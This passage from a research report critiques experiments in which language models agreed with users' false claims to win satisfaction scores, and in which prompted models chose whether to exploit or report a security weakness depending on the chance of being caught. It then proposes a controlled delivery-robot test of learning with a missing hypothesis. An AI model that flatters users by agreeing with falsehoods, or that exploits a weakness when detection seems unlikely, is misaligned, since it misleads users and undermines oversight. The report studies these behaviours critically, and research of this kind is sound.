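In the first experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers tried a 10 by 10 grid of values for p_S and p_H. For each pair, they ran ten trials of 50 steps, showed the model only its ten most recent interactions, and measured its behaviour over roughly the last ten steps.

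The results resembled the theory's predictions. When honesty was rewarded often and agreement rarely, the models were almost always honest, and when the rates were reversed, they almost always agreed. When both were rewarded often, the results varied widely between runs. The models switched between the two actions most often when both were rewarded rarely.

However, a much simpler rule, with no model of the user, produces a similar pattern. Suppose an agent repeats its last action if it earned a point and switches if it didn't. If honesty earns a point 90% of the time and agreement 10%, the agent is honest in nine rounds out of ten. If both earn a point 20% of the time, it switches in 80% of rounds. If both earn a point 80% of the time, it switches in only 20%, so it tends to stay with one action for several rounds and its behaviour over ten rounds varies a lot.

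An agent with a correct model may also get stuck when both rates are high, because it doesn't explore. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the language models assume the two rates add up to 1. Researchers could test this more directly by showing a model a record in which it had only ever agreed, and had succeeded six times in ten, then asking how likely a correction was to succeed. If the model held the false assumption, it should answer about 40%. Xu and colleagues used measures that depend only on actions, so we don't know what the models would have predicted.

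The short memory also makes it hard to apply the theory, which describes an agent whose beliefs settle as its data accumulate. After playing an arm with a 60% success rate for a long time, an agent that remembers everything has almost certainly seen more successes than failures. If it remembers only ten results, there is a 17% chance at any given moment that most of them are failures, so it will eventually try the other arm and can't be trapped forever in the way the theorem describes.

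The second experiment used the payoffs of 100, 10 and −100. The language model could exploit a security weakness or report it, and the true probability of being caught ranged from 0 to 1 in eleven steps. Three prompts were meant to produce the three cases of the theorem. The overconfident agents exploited the weakness almost every time, even when the probability of being caught was 1, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when it was 0. The agents in between exploited it less often as the probability rose, but many still did so some of the time above the threshold of 0.45.

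The prompts largely dictated these results. The overconfident agent's prompt described a hacker who estimates the risk at under 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures." A language model that keeps exploiting the weakness after ten failures is following its instructions. The experiment shows that a prompt can make six kinds of language model ignore evidence, but not that the models learned from the evidence and reached the best-fitting hypothesis in an incomplete class.

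Forgetting may explain the behaviour of the agents in between. Their prompt told them to estimate the risk from the observed frequency and to keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose such an agent is certain to be caught whenever it exploits the weakness, and it does so once. Its estimate rises to 0.6, so it reports honestly for the next ten rounds. By then the failure has dropped out of its record, and it has no evidence against trying again. If it tries again each time this happens, it will exploit the weakness once every eleven rounds, or about 9% of the time, whereas a Bayesian with a full memory would have stopped.

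Xu and colleagues justify treating the language models as Bayesians by citing theoretical work in which learning from a prompt amounts to Bayesian inference. Researchers dispute whether language models learn this way, and the two experiments don't test it.

They recommend making agents safe by giving them only pessimistic hypotheses. This may suit a designer who wants above all else to prevent an action. But an agent that reports when there is no risk gets 10 instead of 100 by its own utility function. It loses 90 a round, the same as the overconfident agent does when the risk is 0.9, so it pursues its goal just as badly.

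### A direct test

None of these experiments separates the effect of a missing hypothesis from the effects of exploration, planning and memory. The design below, which is this report's own proposal, could do so.

The delivery robot could be the test case. Suppose the world has seven hidden states and moves from one to the next every night, whatever the robot does. In each state, a parcel sent over the bridge arrives on time with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and a parcel sent by road has its own probability from the same three values. The robot's hypotheses are all the three-state worlds of this kind, with equal priors. There are 27 ways to link three states and 729 ways to assign the probabilities, which gives 19,683 hypotheses. The experimenter draws 1,000 seven-state worlds at random, leaves out any that a three-state world could reproduce, and runs each of the rest for 10,000 days.

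For the control, the experimenter adds the true seven-state world to the robot's hypothesis class as hypothesis number 19,684. The world, the learner and the amount of computation barely change. If the robot still does badly, a missing hypothesis isn't the cause.

Second, the experiment should vary whether the robot's actions affect its data. In one condition, the robot is told every evening how both routes did, and in the other, it is told only about the route it used. To prevent failures caused by too little exploration, every learner should try a random route on one day in ten, and the experimenter should leave those days out of the scores. The trial days should be chosen at random, because the fixed schedule from the two-armed example (rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would never test three of the days in a seven-day cycle.

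The experiment should also vary the goal, because the same beliefs can serve one goal well and another badly. Suppose ships close the bridge one day a week. Its success rate is 0.1 on that day and 0.9 on the other six, while the road's is always 0.5. A three-state world can't represent a seven-day cycle, and the best-fitting hypotheses give the bridge a success rate of 0.9 every day, although its true average is 0.79.

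If a late parcel is worth nothing, this error hardly matters. The robot takes the bridge every day and delivers an average of 5.5 parcels a week on time, compared with 5.9 for an agent that knows the timetable. The error matters more if each late parcel has a payoff of −5 and the robot can keep a parcel at home for a payoff of 0. The robot then expects a weekly payoff of 2.8 from the bridge but gets −2, while an agent that knew the timetable would get 2.4. In the control, the robot's hypotheses include the true one, and about six weeks of evidence from the bridge are enough on average to make up for that hypothesis's small prior.

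We can calculate the result for this case in advance, so we could use it to check the program. The random worlds would show how often such failures occur, which the existing theorems don't establish.

The experiment should compare the Bayesian with at least two other systems. One uses the same 19,683 hypotheses but, like the method of Joseph and colleagues, scores each by what its recommended choices would have earned. The other is a Q-learner that treats the results of the last three days as its state. The Bayesian updates nearly 20,000 numbers a day and the Q-learner only one, so the Q-learner should replay its old records until it has used as much computing time as the Bayesian.

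The experimenter should record log loss and regret separately over the last 1,000 days, and measure regret against both an agent that knows the true world and the best policy that any of the three-state hypotheses recommends. The difference between these two standards is the regret caused by the limits of the class itself. Any further regret comes from how the learner uses the class.

| Result | What it would support |
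|---|---|
| Without the truth, the Bayesian forecasts worse than the control but earns nearly as much | The missing hypothesis does little harm to the goal |
| The Bayesian has lasting regret even when it hears about both routes, while the control and the reward-based learner do well | Choosing hypotheses by fit is the problem, as Demski feared |
| The Bayesian has lasting regret only when it hears about one route, and the control does well | The problem is the loop between actions and data |
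| The control also has lasting regret | Exploration or planning is at fault, so the run says little about missing hypotheses |
| All the learners except the control do badly | The world is too complicated for all of them, and the failure isn't specific to Bayesians |

The results may differ between the two goals. If the Bayesian does well when late parcels carry no penalty and badly when the penalty is 5, the answer to Demski's question depends on the stakes.

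The experimenter should repeat the test with classes of different sizes, because a bad result from a single class could be blamed on the designer's choice of hypotheses. With one state there are 9 hypotheses, with two there are 324, and with four there are about 1.7 million. If the Bayesian's lasting regret shrinks quickly as its class grows, a designer can reduce the harm by buying more computing power. If the regret stays high while a competitor with the same computing time improves, that would support Demski's doubt about Bayesian systems much more strongly than a bad result from any single class could.
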